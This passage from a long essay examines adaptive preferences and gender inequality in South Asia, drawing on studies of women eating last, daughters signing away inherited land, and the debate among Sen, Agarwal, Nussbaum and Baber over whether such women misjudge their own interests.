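There is some evidence that women who eat last are worse nourished. Hathi and colleagues cite an analysis of the national survey in which these women were more likely to be underweight than other women at every level of household spending, so poverty alone cannot explain the difference. Lalji (2022) used both rounds of the survey and also found that women who ate later, or whose families had no fixed order, were more likely to be underweight and had poorer general health. But neither analysis measured what anyone ate, and families that serve men first may also make women work harder.

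In *Diets of Men and Women in Rural Bangladesh Are Equitable but Suboptimal*, Coleman, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found much less inequality between men's and women's diets than most earlier work had reported. They used surveys of 4,992 very poor households in 2012 and 4,000 farm households in 2015–16. Interviewers recorded the ingredients of each dish and how much of it each person had eaten the day before. The researchers then divided each person's calories by an estimate of their needs, based on age, sex, occupation and any pregnancy or breastfeeding.

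| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor households: calories eaten | 2,715 | 2,303 |
| Very poor households: share of needs met | 94% | 92% |
| Farm households: calories eaten | 2,497 | 2,220 |
| Farm households: share of needs met | 87% | 97% |

Women ate less than men but also needed less, and in the farm households they came closer than men to meeting their needs. Men's and women's diets were poor and nearly the same in quality. More than 60% of people ate too few calories, and about 95% had diets poor enough to put them at high risk of missing nutrients or developing chronic disease.

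These results depend on assumptions about how hard women work. The researchers classed 71% of the women in farm households as doing only light physical activity, and people tend to underrate housework. When they recalculated on the extreme assumption that no woman's activity was light, men did better than women, but by 5% at most. Under a different assumption about the needs of mothers who breastfeed older babies, women in the very poor households did 7% better than men. Pregnant and breastfeeding women in those households did fare worse than men, perhaps because their families had no extra food to give them.

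In nearly every household, the wife who had cooked the food recalled everyone's portions. She might understate her own portion to seem modest, or overstate it to hide that she went short. She might also miss what her husband ate elsewhere. *What adults in rural South Asia eat and when they eat it* (Scott, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of men in rural Bangladesh snack, compared with 33% of women. Coleman and colleagues checked the wives' accounts against men's reports of food from outside the home, and the two differed by only about 17 grams per household per day.

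Bangladesh may have been more unequal in the past. Incomes there have risen about sixfold since 2000, and women now die at lower rates than men. India may also differ from Bangladesh today. *What Are People Eating in South Asia?* reports that women are less likely than men to eat meat, fish, eggs and dairy in every country it covers, especially India and Afghanistan. A family could therefore divide its calories fairly and still leave its women short of iron.

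In *Socio-Economic Identity and Intra-Household Distribution of Consumption in India*, Bandyopadhyay and Maity (2023) used a statistical model to estimate how much of a household's total consumption, not just food, goes to each member. They found a larger gap between men and women in cities than in the countryside. According to BasisPoint Insight's *How Caste and Soil Texture Skew Consumption Within Indian Households*, spending per man and per child is 54–68% higher in urban than in rural areas, but spending per woman is only 5.5–19% higher. If these estimates are correct, a wife in a richer household is not necessarily much better off. But they come from a model, and nobody directly observed the spending on each person.

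The most serious evidence concerns girls. Hathi and colleagues cite research showing that Indian families breastfeed baby girls for a shorter time than boys and give girls less and worse food. Baby girls do not choose this, whatever explains the choices of adult women. Sen calculated in 1987 that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's, and he attributed much of the shortfall to unequal nutrition and medical care.

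### Whether women who eat last are content

If wives who ate last had come to accept it, they might report no more distress than other women. Hathi and colleagues tested whether they reported more, although their purpose was to learn about mental health. In 2018 they telephoned randomly generated numbers in Bihar, Jharkhand and Maharashtra, with women interviewing women. The analysis covered 1,218 women aged 25 or over who were or had been married, of whom 519 lived in households where women ate last. Each woman answered six yes-or-no questions about the previous 30 days.

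Women who ate last reported every symptom more often. For example, 59% had trouble sleeping, compared with 33% of the others, and 54% had trouble thinking clearly, compared with 31%. Thoughts of ending their lives were common in both groups, at 53% and 39%.

The women who ate last were also poorer and less educated. Before adjustment, their odds of reporting more symptoms were 2.6 times those of the other women. After the researchers adjusted for age, schooling, possessions, religion, caste and state, the odds were still 1.9 times as high. This does not prove that eating last causes distress, because hunger could produce some of these symptoms, and a family that makes women wait for their meals may mistreat them in other ways. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the working phone numbers the researchers called led to an interview, so the sample may be unrepresentative, though they weighted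 it to match the census.

Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these women had adapted so fully that nothing bothered them. Adaptation may affect some of their answers more than others. Hathi and colleagues mention earlier research in which young Indian women reported being happier than young men did, perhaps because a good wife is supposed to seem happy. A question about sleep has less to do with being a good wife, so a woman may answer it more frankly.

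### Why women eat last

How a family divides its food does not show whether the wife takes less because she cares about her husband's share or because she has less bargaining power. In the worked example, the wife who gives some weight to her husband's food gets about 2.7 units. A wife who cares only about her own food would get the same amount if her husband's fallback were about 5.7 instead of 4.

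Researchers have therefore asked people why women eat last, and the reasons vary. Some families see it as a way for women to show respect to husbands and in-laws. Others say the cook has to eat last so that everyone else can have hot flatbread. In *How gender norms affect anemia in select villages in rural Odisha, India*, one woman says of her husband and children, "Their care is first. Then, I think about myself." Another participant says men eat first because people in every village give them more importance. But some families in the same villages eat together, and a health worker there attributes this to their belief that everyone is equal.

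A woman may say she eats last out of respect because that is the acceptable reason. *Do changes in women's household status in Nepal improve access to food* reports interviews with newly married women, their husbands and their mothers-in-law, and concludes that eating last reflected power within the family and was not really a choice. The custom was more common in homes that were short of food, and it changed with a woman's status. If women ate last purely out of conviction, a rise in status should make little difference. But the custom might require deference only from new brides, in which case a woman could follow it sincerely at each stage of her life.

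Data from India also suggest that power helps explain who eats last. Hathi and colleagues used the national survey to examine who had the most say over eight kinds of decision, such as what to do when the woman falls ill. Women who had the most say over seven or eight of them were 26 percentage points less likely to eat last than otherwise similar women in the same three states who had the most say over none. A more egalitarian family might both consult its women and eat with them, so this doesn't show that giving a woman more say would change when she eats. Experiments that raise women's control of money come closer to testing that. The economist Bina Agarwal has argued, against Sen, that many women see their own interests clearly and lack only the power to act on them. The Nepalese and Indian findings fit her view at least as well as his.

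Sen continued to emphasise perception. In a 1998 interview discussed in Erasmo's *Self-sacrifice* (2021), he said that rural Indian women had told anthropologists they did not feel deprived. He explained that they identified with their families, and added that in such cases being more self-interested "may do the world a lot more good". Erasmo argues that this identification is a separate motive, which differs from both sympathy and commitment because it aims at the family's welfare, and that it is typical of women in rural India but absent in the West.

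The claim about the West is wrong. *A Scoping Review of Household Factors Contributing to Dietary Quality*, which covers low-income families in the United States, describes a 2021 study by Taylor, Foster and Mobley of 25 pairs of mothers and fathers with a young child. Parents commonly reduced the quality of their own food to feed their children, and mothers were significantly more likely than fathers to restrict what they ate. The sample is tiny, but the study compares men and women in the same families. It also concerns sacrifice for a child, which people may regard differently from sacrifice for a husband. In *Household food practices and implications for food security and child feeding*, a study of Timor-Leste, one participant says that adults in general can eat or not eat, but children must not go hungry.

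Mothers go hungry for their children for different reasons. One mother in *I’m Doing the Best that I Can*, an interview study of women who could not always afford enough food, said that she would do without before she let her children go hungry. Another, who cut back several times a week, said that the authorities would take her children away if they were not eating properly, but that nobody would punish her for her own diet, and "it's not hurting anybody, but me". She presumably loved her children too, but she was also trying to avoid a penalty that an observer at her table would not see.

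Under a definition by the philosopher Mark Overvold, which Erasmo quotes, an act is self-sacrifice only if the person expects to lose by it, acts voluntarily and could have done something better for themselves. That mother plainly expected to lose, though the threat of losing her children makes it less clear that she acted voluntarily. A wife who sincerely says that she isn't deprived, and sees no loss in eating what the others leave, does not meet the definition, even though she may be just as underfed.

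## Sisters who give up their share of family land

Daughters in much of rural India sign over inherited land to their brothers, a practice known in Rajasthan as *haq tyag*, or giving up a right. The Quint's *Defying Tradition, Women in India Embrace Property Ownership* describes how K Bina Devi and her sister did this a few days before Bina Devi's wedding. Their family called them into the living room, where they signed away their share of the family property to their four brothers in front of village elders. Everyone congratulated the sisters, and there were sweets.

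Bina Devi said of refusing to sign, "Our relationship with the family will break, and people will speak ill of us." An economist who saw only the signed paper would not know this, and would conclude that both sisters preferred their brothers to have the property. A state official told the same reporters that the custom is voluntary, then admitted that some women may not sign willingly and asked how anyone could check.

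### What the law gives a daughter

Before 1956, most Hindu women could inherit a father's property only if he had no male relatives in the male line for four generations. That year, the Hindu Succession Act gave daughters the same share as sons in a man's separate property if he left no will. But UNU-WIDER's *WIDER Annual Lecture 25* explains that only sons had a right by birth to joint family property. Some states also had their own farmland rules that favoured men.

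An amendment in 2005 made daughters joint owners by birth too, whether or not they were married, and it applied to farmland. Suppose a widower with one son and one daughter holds 12 acres of joint family land. Under the 1956 rules, he and his son would each have had a claim to 6 acres. If he died without a will, his children would have divided his 6 acres equally, leaving the son with 9 acres and the daughter with 3. Under the 2005 rules, the father and both children each have a claim to 4 acres, and the children end up with 6 each after dividing their father's share.

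A father can still leave his own share to his sons in a will. Daughters in Scheduled Tribes remain outside the Act, and in 2025 the Rajasthan High Court called for it to be amended, according to SCC Online's *Section 2(2) of Hindu Succession Act must be amended* (2025). Women whom the Act covers can also lose in court. ThePrint's *India's inheritance system is complex but one thing is clear* (2025) cites research by Bina Agarwal and the legal researcher Shruthi Naik, who found that courts denied women their share of joint property in 48% of the cases they examined. Between 2016 and 2020 the Supreme Court changed its position four times, mainly on whether a daughter could claim if her father had died before the amendment.

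### How many sisters give up their share

The most direct figures come from outside Rajasthan. For *What Is Preventing Women from Inheriting Land?*, Sircar and Pal (2014) surveyed 1,440 women in Andhra Pradesh, Bihar and Madhya Pradesh and found that 61% had signed certificates giving up their rights to parental land in favour of their brothers. Of the women whose parents owned land, only 13% had inherited some or expected to. The share was 30% in Andhra Pradesh but 8% in Bihar and 6% in Madhya Pradesh. These figures may not hold for whole states, because the researchers chose districts with many women farmers.

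Sircar and Pal estimate that landowners' daughters should have inherited an average of about an eighth of an acre each. The daughters had received or expected less than a tenth of that. Families often say that a daughter has already received her share as dowry, but the average dowry among these women was worth about 35,700 rupees, while the land could be worth up to 60,000. The dowry also goes to her in-laws, not to her.

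Women who do own land have mostly acquired it through marriage, mainly by inheriting it from their husbands. Agarwal, Anthwal and Mahesh (2020), in *Which women own land in India?*, used surveys of villages in nine states and found that 8.4% of women in landowning households owned any land in 2014, nine years after the reform strengthened daughters' rights. Widows were 18 percentage points more likely to own land than otherwise similar women.

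### What a sister gets for signing

In *Persisting Inequalities*, Mathur (2016) reports that women in the Sriganganagar district of Rajasthan gave two reasons for letting their brothers have the land. They said that people would accuse them of not loving their brothers if they refused, and that they relied on their brothers for security. A woman in northern India usually moves to her husband's village when she marries. If he beats her, or dies and his family turns her out, she may have nowhere to go except her parents' house, which by then may belong to her brother.

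The political scientist Rachel Brulé also says in NYU Abu Dhabi's *Winds of Change for Women's Rights* that a woman's brother is the one who helps when something goes wrong in her marriage. She adds that some women's demands for property have ended in violence, even murder.

In *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations*, Agarwal (1997) observes that a man in northern India rarely needs to tell his sister that he will cut her off if she claims her share of the family land. Both of them know that breaking contact would hurt her a great deal and him only a little, so she may never raise the subject, and an observer would record her share as a gift to him.

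Officials can add to the pressure. In 2021, according to Khabar Lahariya's *Keeping dignity at the centre of women’s land rights*, a land official in Rajasthan appealed to women to make Raksha Bandhan, a festival for brothers and sisters, "memorable" by giving up their parental farmland. In the letter, which Outlook India quotes, the official warned that siblings who fall out over land often die without speaking to each other.

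Inheriting doesn't always cause a rift. Mathur describes Joginder Kaur, a 70-year-old Sikh widow who gave four bighas of land to each of her five daughters. Her sons and daughters still get on well. But the decision was hers, so no daughter had to demand land from her brothers, and the sons continued to manage the land.

### Why a woman who values her own welfare might sign

Consider a sister who cares only about her own welfare and understands it perfectly. If she claims, she will get land worth *L* with probability *s*, at a cost of *C* in fees, time and travel. If she signs, she keeps the visits, gifts and welcome at her parents' home, which are worth *V* to her. She also improves her chances in a crisis. Let *p* be the probability that she will one day need her brother to take her in, *H* the value of that help, and *d* the amount by which signing raises the probability that he gives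 it. She does better by signing if:

*pdH* + *V* > *sL* − *C*

In this example, the land is worth 60,000 rupees, the top of Sircar and Pal's range. The other numbers are invented. If a sister has an even chance of winning and the claim costs her 10,000 rupees, claiming is worth 0.5 × 60,000 − 10,000 = 20,000 rupees. She also has a 15% chance of needing rescue, which would be worth 200,000 rupees to her. Her brother would help with probability 0.8 if she had signed and 0.1 if she had claimed, so the difference, *d*, is 0.7. The insurance she gets from signing is therefore worth 0.15 × 0.7 × 200,000 = 21,000 rupees. Adding 10,000 for the ordinary relationship with her brother makes signing worth 31,000 rupees.

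She signs even though the calculation gives no weight to her brother's happiness and she has not undervalued herself. If she could claim for free and be certain of winning, claiming would be worth 60,000 and she would do that instead. She would also claim if her brother were unreliable. If the probability that he would help after she signed were 0.3, the insurance would be worth only 6,000 and signing 16,000 in total. Sircar and Pal cite a warning by N.C. Saxena that the support women hope to secure may never materialise.

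The comparison leaves out some of the value of land. Owning it might make a sister's husband treat her better, so she is less likely to need rescuing. But an eighth of an acre in her brothers' village would not support her, and she might struggle to farm it from her husband's village. Claiming land can also cost much more than 10,000 rupees. Mathur describes a study of 120 land cases that women brought in Rajasthan's revenue courts, many of which had been pending for more than 20 years.

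### Agarwal's case against Sen

Agarwal doubts Sen's claim that many Indian women get a worse deal because they attach little value to their own welfare, and thinks the limited evidence suggests otherwise. People may go along with an unequal arrangement because they fully or partly believe in it, are afraid, or see no alternative. Their public behaviour looks the same in every case, so Agarwal examines what women do when their husbands and in-laws are not watching.

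Her examples come from ethnographers who spent time with village women or interviewed them where they could speak freely. In Bangladesh, one woman stored rice at another's house to hide it from her husband, and another had a neighbour raise a goat for her. Wives in north-western Pakistan secretly sold household grain, which their husbands considered theft but they considered payment for their work. Sri Lankan women who made coir, a coconut fibre, hid their earnings in several places. If a husband beat his wife for the money, she could reveal one hiding place and let him think he had it all. Other women held secret picnics or pretended to be possessed by a spirit that demanded food their families normally denied them.

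These women very likely had some idea of their own interests. Some kept goats and cows at their parents' homes, out of their in-laws' reach, which would have given them another reason to stay on good terms with their brothers.

Agarwal also doubts that women's sacrifices show that they are more altruistic than men. Mothers in northern India often favour sons over daughters, which is easier to explain by their dependence on sons in old age than by altruism. Among the Khasi of north-eastern India, who pass property down through women, wives do not wait to eat when their husbands are out late. More village women in Bangladesh now claim family land that women of their mothers' generation would have left to their brothers. Agarwal points out that relatives there have become less dependable, so both generations may have acted in their own interest. The unreliable brother in the example above changes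 his sister's interests in the same way.

She grants that women don't question every norm. Some resent men's control of money but accept that childcare is women's work. She also thinks that both sexes act from a mixture of altruism and self-interest that nobody can measure in advance. But in her view, women mostly need to believe that they *can* do better, and then to have the property, income and support to do so. Her remedy therefore differs from one that starts with raising women's awareness.

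### What can be said for Sen

Most of Agarwal's examples of secret resistance concern cash, food and work, and a woman who hides money from her husband may still think it right to give her brother land. Of the women Sircar and Pal surveyed, 51% said it was wrong for women to claim land from their parents. Fear more easily explains why a woman would not claim land herself than why she would think it wrong for other women to do so, though some may have given the answer that seemed safest. In an earlier survey in two of the three states, 54% of women said they would like to own land, whereas only 11% in Sircar and Pal's survey wanted to inherit it from their parents. When asked why, women mainly mentioned fear of straining family relationships or of rejection by the community, which supports Agarwal's view.

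Interviews with rural women in northern India in 2025 suggest that both of them are partly right. Kocabıçak's *Fighting for a share* reports that most of the women knew their legal rights. One called it "fair" to leave her parents' land to her brothers, because they had no access to the land she benefited from through marriage. That is a considered view, and she may hold it sincerely. But if the land is in her husband's name, she may be counting as her own land that she would lose if the marriage ended, which is close to what Sen meant by a mistaken perception of one's interest. Other women in the study were angry that their husbands' families would give their daughters nothing. One insisted that her share of her parents' land go to her brother's wife, so that at least one woman in the family would own some.

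Sen's account may also explain where the penalties come from. A sister who claims her share loses her reputation only because her neighbours believe that a loving sister would not claim it. Their ideas about what is legitimate make signing away her share her best option, even if she sees her own interests clearly. The neighbours themselves might privately disagree with the custom, each assuming that the others support it.

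Agarwal is right that the signature itself gives no reason to think a woman has misjudged her interests. To find out how many women have, researchers would need to study sisters who no longer depend on their brothers and could easily claim their share. Agarwal's account implies that most of them would claim it. In the example with the unreliable brother, signing is worth 16,000 rupees to the sister and claiming is worth 20,000. Signing also spares her brother an even chance of losing land worth 60,000 rupees, a gain of 30,000. A sister who counted a fifth of that gain as her own would value signing at 22,000 and still sign. Researchers could also ask sisters in private whether they would accept the land if their father gave it to them unasked.

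A woman's decision to claim her share of family land can be as misleading about her welfare as a decision to sign it away. Sircar and Pal found that some men who opposed their sisters' claims encouraged their wives to claim land from the wives' own parents. A woman who goes to court may therefore be obeying her husband, and may lose her brother's protection in return for land that her husband will control.

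### When the law or the village head changed

Five Indian states reformed their inheritance laws before 2005, so researchers could compare women who were covered by the changes with women who were not. In *Women’s Inheritance Rights and Intergenerational Transmission of Resources in India*, Deininger, Goyal and Nagarajan (2013) looked at three generations and found that reform made daughters significantly more likely to inherit land. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Roy that found no effect. In their own data, women in Karnataka and Maharashtra, which both changed the law in 1994, were no more likely to own land than women in states that had not yet changed it.

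Families may have responded in different ways. Suteau's *Inheritance and women's empowerment* found that the reforms improved women's education, especially in rural families with smaller plots. Agarwal and colleagues cite other research that found the reforms increased both suicides among women and parents' preference for sons. In Pakistan, women's economic outcomes improved after the authorities digitised the enforcement of inheritance law. But IGC, a research centre on economic growth, reports that women who turned 18 after the change were less likely to hold a national identity card. A daughter missing from the identity database can still lose her inheritance, so some families may have kept their daughters out of the database. If so, these families were not relying on their daughters to give up the land willingly.

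Brulé's research comes closer to testing what happens when a woman has someone to back her claim. Since 1993, India has reserved some positions as head of a village council for women, and Brulé used the way the state assigns these quotas to compare villages with and without them. Boston University's *Reform, Representation & Resistance* reports that female heads helped women secure their inheritance, but also provoked a backlash from families who now expected the law to be enforced. Women could reduce the backlash by going to the female head while their marriage was being arranged and offering to give up a dowry in exchange for land. In a summary for CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India, Brulé adds that the quotas helped younger women most, because they could still negotiate over both dowry and land. A woman whose parents had paid her dowry years earlier had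 much less to offer in exchange for land.

This supports Agarwal, since women claimed more when they had an ally and something to offer their brothers. But seeing a woman run the village may also have changed what daughters thought they deserved, and a count of who inherited cannot distinguish between these explanations.

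## Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

Sen and Agarwal disagreed about how well Indian women in general understand their own interests. Nussbaum looked instead at a few women who had put up with bad conditions for years and later came to see at least some of those conditions differently. In *Women and Human Development*, she used their stories to argue that a country's basic political principles should not rest on what its people currently want, because people may never have learned to want things they badly need.

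### How the women lived

Vasanti lived in Ahmedabad, a textile city in western India, with a husband who gambled, drank and hit her. In the book's introduction, *Feminism and International Development*, Nussbaum adds that he had a vasectomy for the cash the local government offered and spent the money on drink. The vasectomy left Vasanti without children who might have supported her. She stayed for years. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but it did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She seems to have regarded the beatings as part of a woman's lot after she leaves her own family for her husband's.

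Eventually she went back to her family. She lived in her brothers' shop and made eyeholes for sari hooks there on her late father's machine. Her brothers lent her money for another machine, but she disliked depending on them, so she repaid them with a loan she got with the help of the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an organisation of poor working women with its own bank. By the time Nussbaum met her, she earned 500 rupees a month and had two savings accounts. She and a friend were also helping other battered women go to the police.

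Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum, Kerala, for about 45 years. She balanced twenty bricks at a time on a plank on her head, carried 500 to 700 a day, and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men often began by carrying bricks too, but they could move on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter and safer and paid up to twice as much. Women were never allowed to learn those jobs. At home, Jayamma did all the housework. She also supported the children, because her husband usually spent his wages on tobacco, drink and meals out.

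According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not complain about her pay or her husband's spending, and thought this was simply how things were. She educated her sons but not her daughters. In her sixties, when she could no longer carry bricks, her sons refused to support her, and the village office denied her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons. Her daughters were more willing to help but had few skills for earning money. Jayamma never got a better job, but she learned to make demands on the health service and the government.

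The women near Mahabubnagar, then in the state of Andhra Pradesh, were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. They also did not think it bad that they had no electricity, teachers or buses, since they had never lived any other way. A government programme then introduced consciousness-raising, which usually means discussions that encourage people to question conditions they take for granted. When Nussbaum later asked the women what had changed most, they immediately answered, "We are cleaner now." They were keeping flies off their food, washing more often and pressing the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

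Jayamma's case most resembles those of the wives who eat last, since her family lived on her wages while her husband kept his own. The village women were not giving anything up for others, but their case matters because an observer who judged their needs by what they asked for would have concluded that they did not need clean water.

### Seeing that something is bad and seeing that it is wrong

Nussbaum thinks the women had adapted to their circumstances to different degrees. She describes two steps of awareness, in which a woman comes to see that her situation is bad and then that she has a right to a better one. In her account, Vasanti had to take only the second step, because she had always wanted the violence to stop, while Jayamma and the village women had to take both.

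The difference affects what an observer can learn by asking. If an interviewer had asked Vasanti in private whether she wanted her husband to stop hitting her, she would presumably have said yes. Her answer would have been a good guide to her welfare, even though her decision to stay was a bad guide. The village women would have said they were eating enough, so their answers would have been as misleading as their behaviour.

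The two steps also call for different kinds of help. A nurse can weigh a woman to show her that she is underweight, but no measurement can establish that the government owes her clean water. Even after learning that the water is making her ill, she may conclude only that she is unlucky.

Jayamma may not belong with the village women. In her chapter on adaptive preferences, Nussbaum writes that Jayamma did not think the division of work at the kiln was bad, but in the introduction she says that Jayamma "feels she has a bad deal" and sees no way of changing it. If so, Jayamma had already taken the first step and was closer to Vasanti. She also refused to work as a domestic servant, partly because a servant's "alliance is with a class that is your enemy". She therefore knew something about injustice, though she may have seen it more readily between rich and poor than between men and women.

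### Counting every preference or none

Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes. One, subjective welfarism, counts all existing preferences equally and bases social choices on some total of them. It is attractive because it respects people and imposes nothing on them. But it implies that the kiln's wages should stay unequal because Jayamma accepted them, and that the village did not need clean water until the women began to ask for it.

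Nussbaum calls the opposite extreme platonism, though she doubts that Plato himself held it. A platonist thinks that what people want has no bearing on what is good for them. This view makes it easy to condemn an unjust wage, but it treats the women's experience as irrelevant. Nussbaum thinks it should count for something that the village women were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back.

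Nussbaum does not think many people hold either view in its pure form. She starts with a list of central human capabilities, which she defends by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and then uses people's desires as supporting evidence. She gives most weight to what people want when they are well informed and nobody is intimidating them. Such desires can change the list. She had given property rights little attention because she regarded property as merely a means to other things and associated the subject with American libertarians. Women she met in India persuaded her to give property a much more prominent place because they cared intensely about owning land in their own names.

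Nussbaum also finds it significant that women who have learned to read, or to stand up to a violent husband, do not want to go back. Elster had distinguished adaptive preferences, which change back when circumstances do, from preferences that come from learning. Someone might prefer the city while living there and the country after moving to a farm, but a woman who has learned to read does not start to prefer illiteracy when she moves to a village without books.

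Some women do return to a traditional life, but Nussbaum argues that they rarely want to take the choice away from others. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil, but when a political group asked her to help make it compulsory, she vehemently opposed the idea.

A one-way change in preferences is weaker evidence of improvement than it first appears. People who start smoking also find it hard to stop, and people who get used to driving rarely enjoy going back to the bus. Showing that the women's new preferences are better, and not merely hard to reverse, would require saying what the women gained. With clean water the gain is easy to identify, because fewer of them would fall ill.

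### Whether facts and careful thought would be enough

Many economists and philosophers agree that people's existing preferences can be mistaken but want to correct them without bringing in anyone else's idea of a good life. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for them. He meant their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

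Nussbaum argues that Harsanyi's test depends on its last condition more than he admits. Jayamma, who accepted her lot, knew most of the relevant facts, having watched men move on to better jobs for 45 years. Her reasoning was not obviously careless either, since getting angry about something she could not change would only have made her days worse. More facts and more careful thought might have left her just as resigned.

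Harsanyi could say that a woman who has grown used to thinking of inequality as women's lot is not in the right state of mind. But he would then have to describe a better one, in which she presumably feels no fear or deference and has a sense of her own worth. Nussbaum thinks these are excellent requirements, but they introduce values other than the woman's own, and Harsanyi had promised to rely only on the person's own values.

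He departed from that promise again by leaving preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the total. He argued that utilitarianism, the view that we should do the most good for everyone, rests on goodwill towards others. Nussbaum takes this to show that he cared more about respecting people as equals than about satisfying preferences.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out. He counted a desire as rational if it survived what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and clearly considers the available facts, with no rewards, no moral language and no pressure from anyone important. Brandt thought this would remove, among other things, desires that people have only because their culture taught them. One of his examples was an aversion to marrying someone of another race or religion.

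Nussbaum objects that an untaught child might not develop a hatred of cruelty or a concern for the poor either. If Brandt's therapy removes everything people learn from their culture, it removes too much, and if it removes only the bad parts, he has used his own values to pick them out. Brandt also held that adults are mistaken to care intensely about what others think of them, particularly their parents. That might be good advice for an American professor, but a brother's opinion is extremely important to a sister who may one day need to live in his house.

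Nussbaum's other example comes from Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who made videos for SEWA. Datania said that poor women who saw other poor women on film doing health work gained the confidence to learn it themselves. Nussbaum points out that women can also learn from videos to stay indoors or to believe they were made for abuse. She argues that we call one change an improvement and the other a corruption because we already value self-respect and economic independence.

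A defender of informed preferences can reply that Datania's videos gave women the true belief that someone like them could do the job, while a video suggesting that women cannot learn such work would give them a false belief. This reply doesn't cover every case, because a video could truthfully show contented women who never leave the house, and some viewers might come to want that life.

Nussbaum also uses a short story by Rabindranath Tagore to show that clear thinking may achieve little. The narrator of "Haimanti" loves his wife, knows that his family's cruelty is making her ill and knows that he could take her away. He does nothing, because generations of tradition have taught him that a man should give up his wife for his family, and she dies. He describes his own cowardice lucidly. The story makes it easy to imagine that someone could understand his situation and still fail to act,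 though it is not evidence about how real husbands behave.

The argument works better against some uses of informed preferences than others. Suppose someone had offered Jayamma the choice between carrying bricks and the lighter job of loading the kiln at twice the pay. Nothing in either account of her life suggests she would have turned down the lighter job. Harsanyi's test would then give the right answer about her welfare without Nussbaum's list. It would not show whether her treatment at the kiln was unjust, which matters more to Nussbaum because she is writing about constitutional principles.

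The village women fit Harsanyi's theory even better, at least on health, because whether they were malnourished was a medical question and they were wrong about it. Nussbaum accepts that supplying facts and correcting errors of logic will partly solve the theorist's problem. But this may not give people the belief that they deserve better.

### Baber's reply

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks the women wanted better lives all along. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), she defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another after careful thought, given all the relevant information. People can have such a preference without feeling any longing. Baber, for example, has dieted for so long that she no longer craves bread and cheese, but she would choose them over vegetables and tofu if they did not make her gain weight. Losing the craving has made her better off,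 but she would be even better off if she could eat the cheese without gaining weight.

Baber applies the same reasoning to Jayamma, whose preferences she ranks as follows:

1. A better job, with no frustration.
2. Her current job, with no frustration.
3. Her current job, with frustration.

Jayamma had no better job available, so she did as well as she could by not dwelling on it. Her calm was a sensible way to cope with poor options and did not show that she liked her work. In the terms used for the night-shift mother, she made a constrained choice.

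Baber also ranks Vasanti's options by her preferences, with a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and no home last. Vasanti stayed because she believed, wrongly but with good reason, that leaving would put her on the street. Nussbaum, retelling the story in The Nation's *What Makes Life Good?*, writes that many women in Vasanti's position do end up there, with no alternative but sex work.

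Her choice could change even if her preferences stayed the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe home is worth 1 to her, the marriage 0.4 and the street 0. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that her brothers will take her in, leaving is worth 0.2, so she stays. If she learns that the chance is really 90%, leaving is worth 0.9, so she goes. An observer who saw her stay could infer only that she put the chance below 40%, and even that would require knowing how bad the marriage was for her.

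Nussbaum could accept most of this. She claimed only that Vasanti had not thought of the violence as a violation of her rights, not that Vasanti liked it. She also comes close to Baber's view when she discusses Gary Becker's point that prejudice leads women and minorities to invest too little in their own education. In a note, she suggests that such a woman's false beliefs about what schooling could do for her distort her preference for little schooling, but not her general preference for a flourishing life.

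They disagree more sharply about Andhra Pradesh. Baber doubts that the women there would have told a visitor that they enjoyed malnutrition and disliked clean water. In her view, they did not expect their conditions to improve because they had never seen anything improve. When the programme showed them what they could get, they tried to get it. She contrasts them with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. Several became attached to their captors, rejected official help and defended the robbers even after their own release. Baber argues that the hostages' preferences really had changed, since they did not take the chance to escape.

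But the women's later protests don't show which explanation is right. They would have protested whether the programme told them about options they would always have chosen or persuaded them to value health and cleanliness more highly. A better test would be to install a clean tap in a similar village without any consciousness-raising, tell people only that the water is safe, and see whether they use it. Using it immediately would support Baber's explanation, while continuing to go to the old pond because the tap seemed pointless would support Nussbaum's.

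### When people learn about other moral codes

Baber counts knowledge of other people's moral codes as information, along with facts about water or wages. She applies this definition to surveys that asked women whether a husband is ever justified in beating his wife. In Nigeria, the share of women who said yes fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many of the women who said yes were reporting the local rules, not endorsing them. Someone who has never heard of other rules may not see a difference between what people around her permit and what is right. Women with secondary education were less likely to accept wife-beating, which Baber attributes to their knowing more about how people live elsewhere.

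This is a plausible reading of an ambiguous question, but we cannot tell from the survey figures which women had learned about other codes and which had changed their minds for another reason. Education may also have made it easier for women to answer honestly, or taught them which answer an interviewer would approve of.

Nussbaum's objection to Harsanyi also applies here. A woman with full information would know about codes that treat men and women as equals and about codes stricter than her own. Information alone would not settle which she should adopt. Baber accepts that some women might know all the alternatives and still prefer to live under a code that allows their husbands to beat them. On her account, such a woman is better off living by that code than by the alternatives she ranks below it. Nussbaum would say that society is failing her if it does not protect her from violence, whatever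 she prefers.

The two philosophers also disagree about remedies. Baber considers consciousness-raising wasteful and humiliating, and thinks poor women need money and public goods such as roads, electricity and policing. This view fits Jayamma well, since she needed a better-paid job much more than a discussion about her rights. It fits the village women less well, because a family that does not know it is malnourished may spend extra money on something other than food. Someone also has to explain to them that flies contaminate food.

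Baber also finds it insulting to tell poor women that poverty has damaged their minds. Khader shares some of this worry but keeps the idea of adaptive preferences. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy, partly because thinking they do would encourage objectionable ways of changing their minds. She wants aid workers to deliberate with people about what keeps them from a good life as they see it.

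### Which preferences count as adaptive

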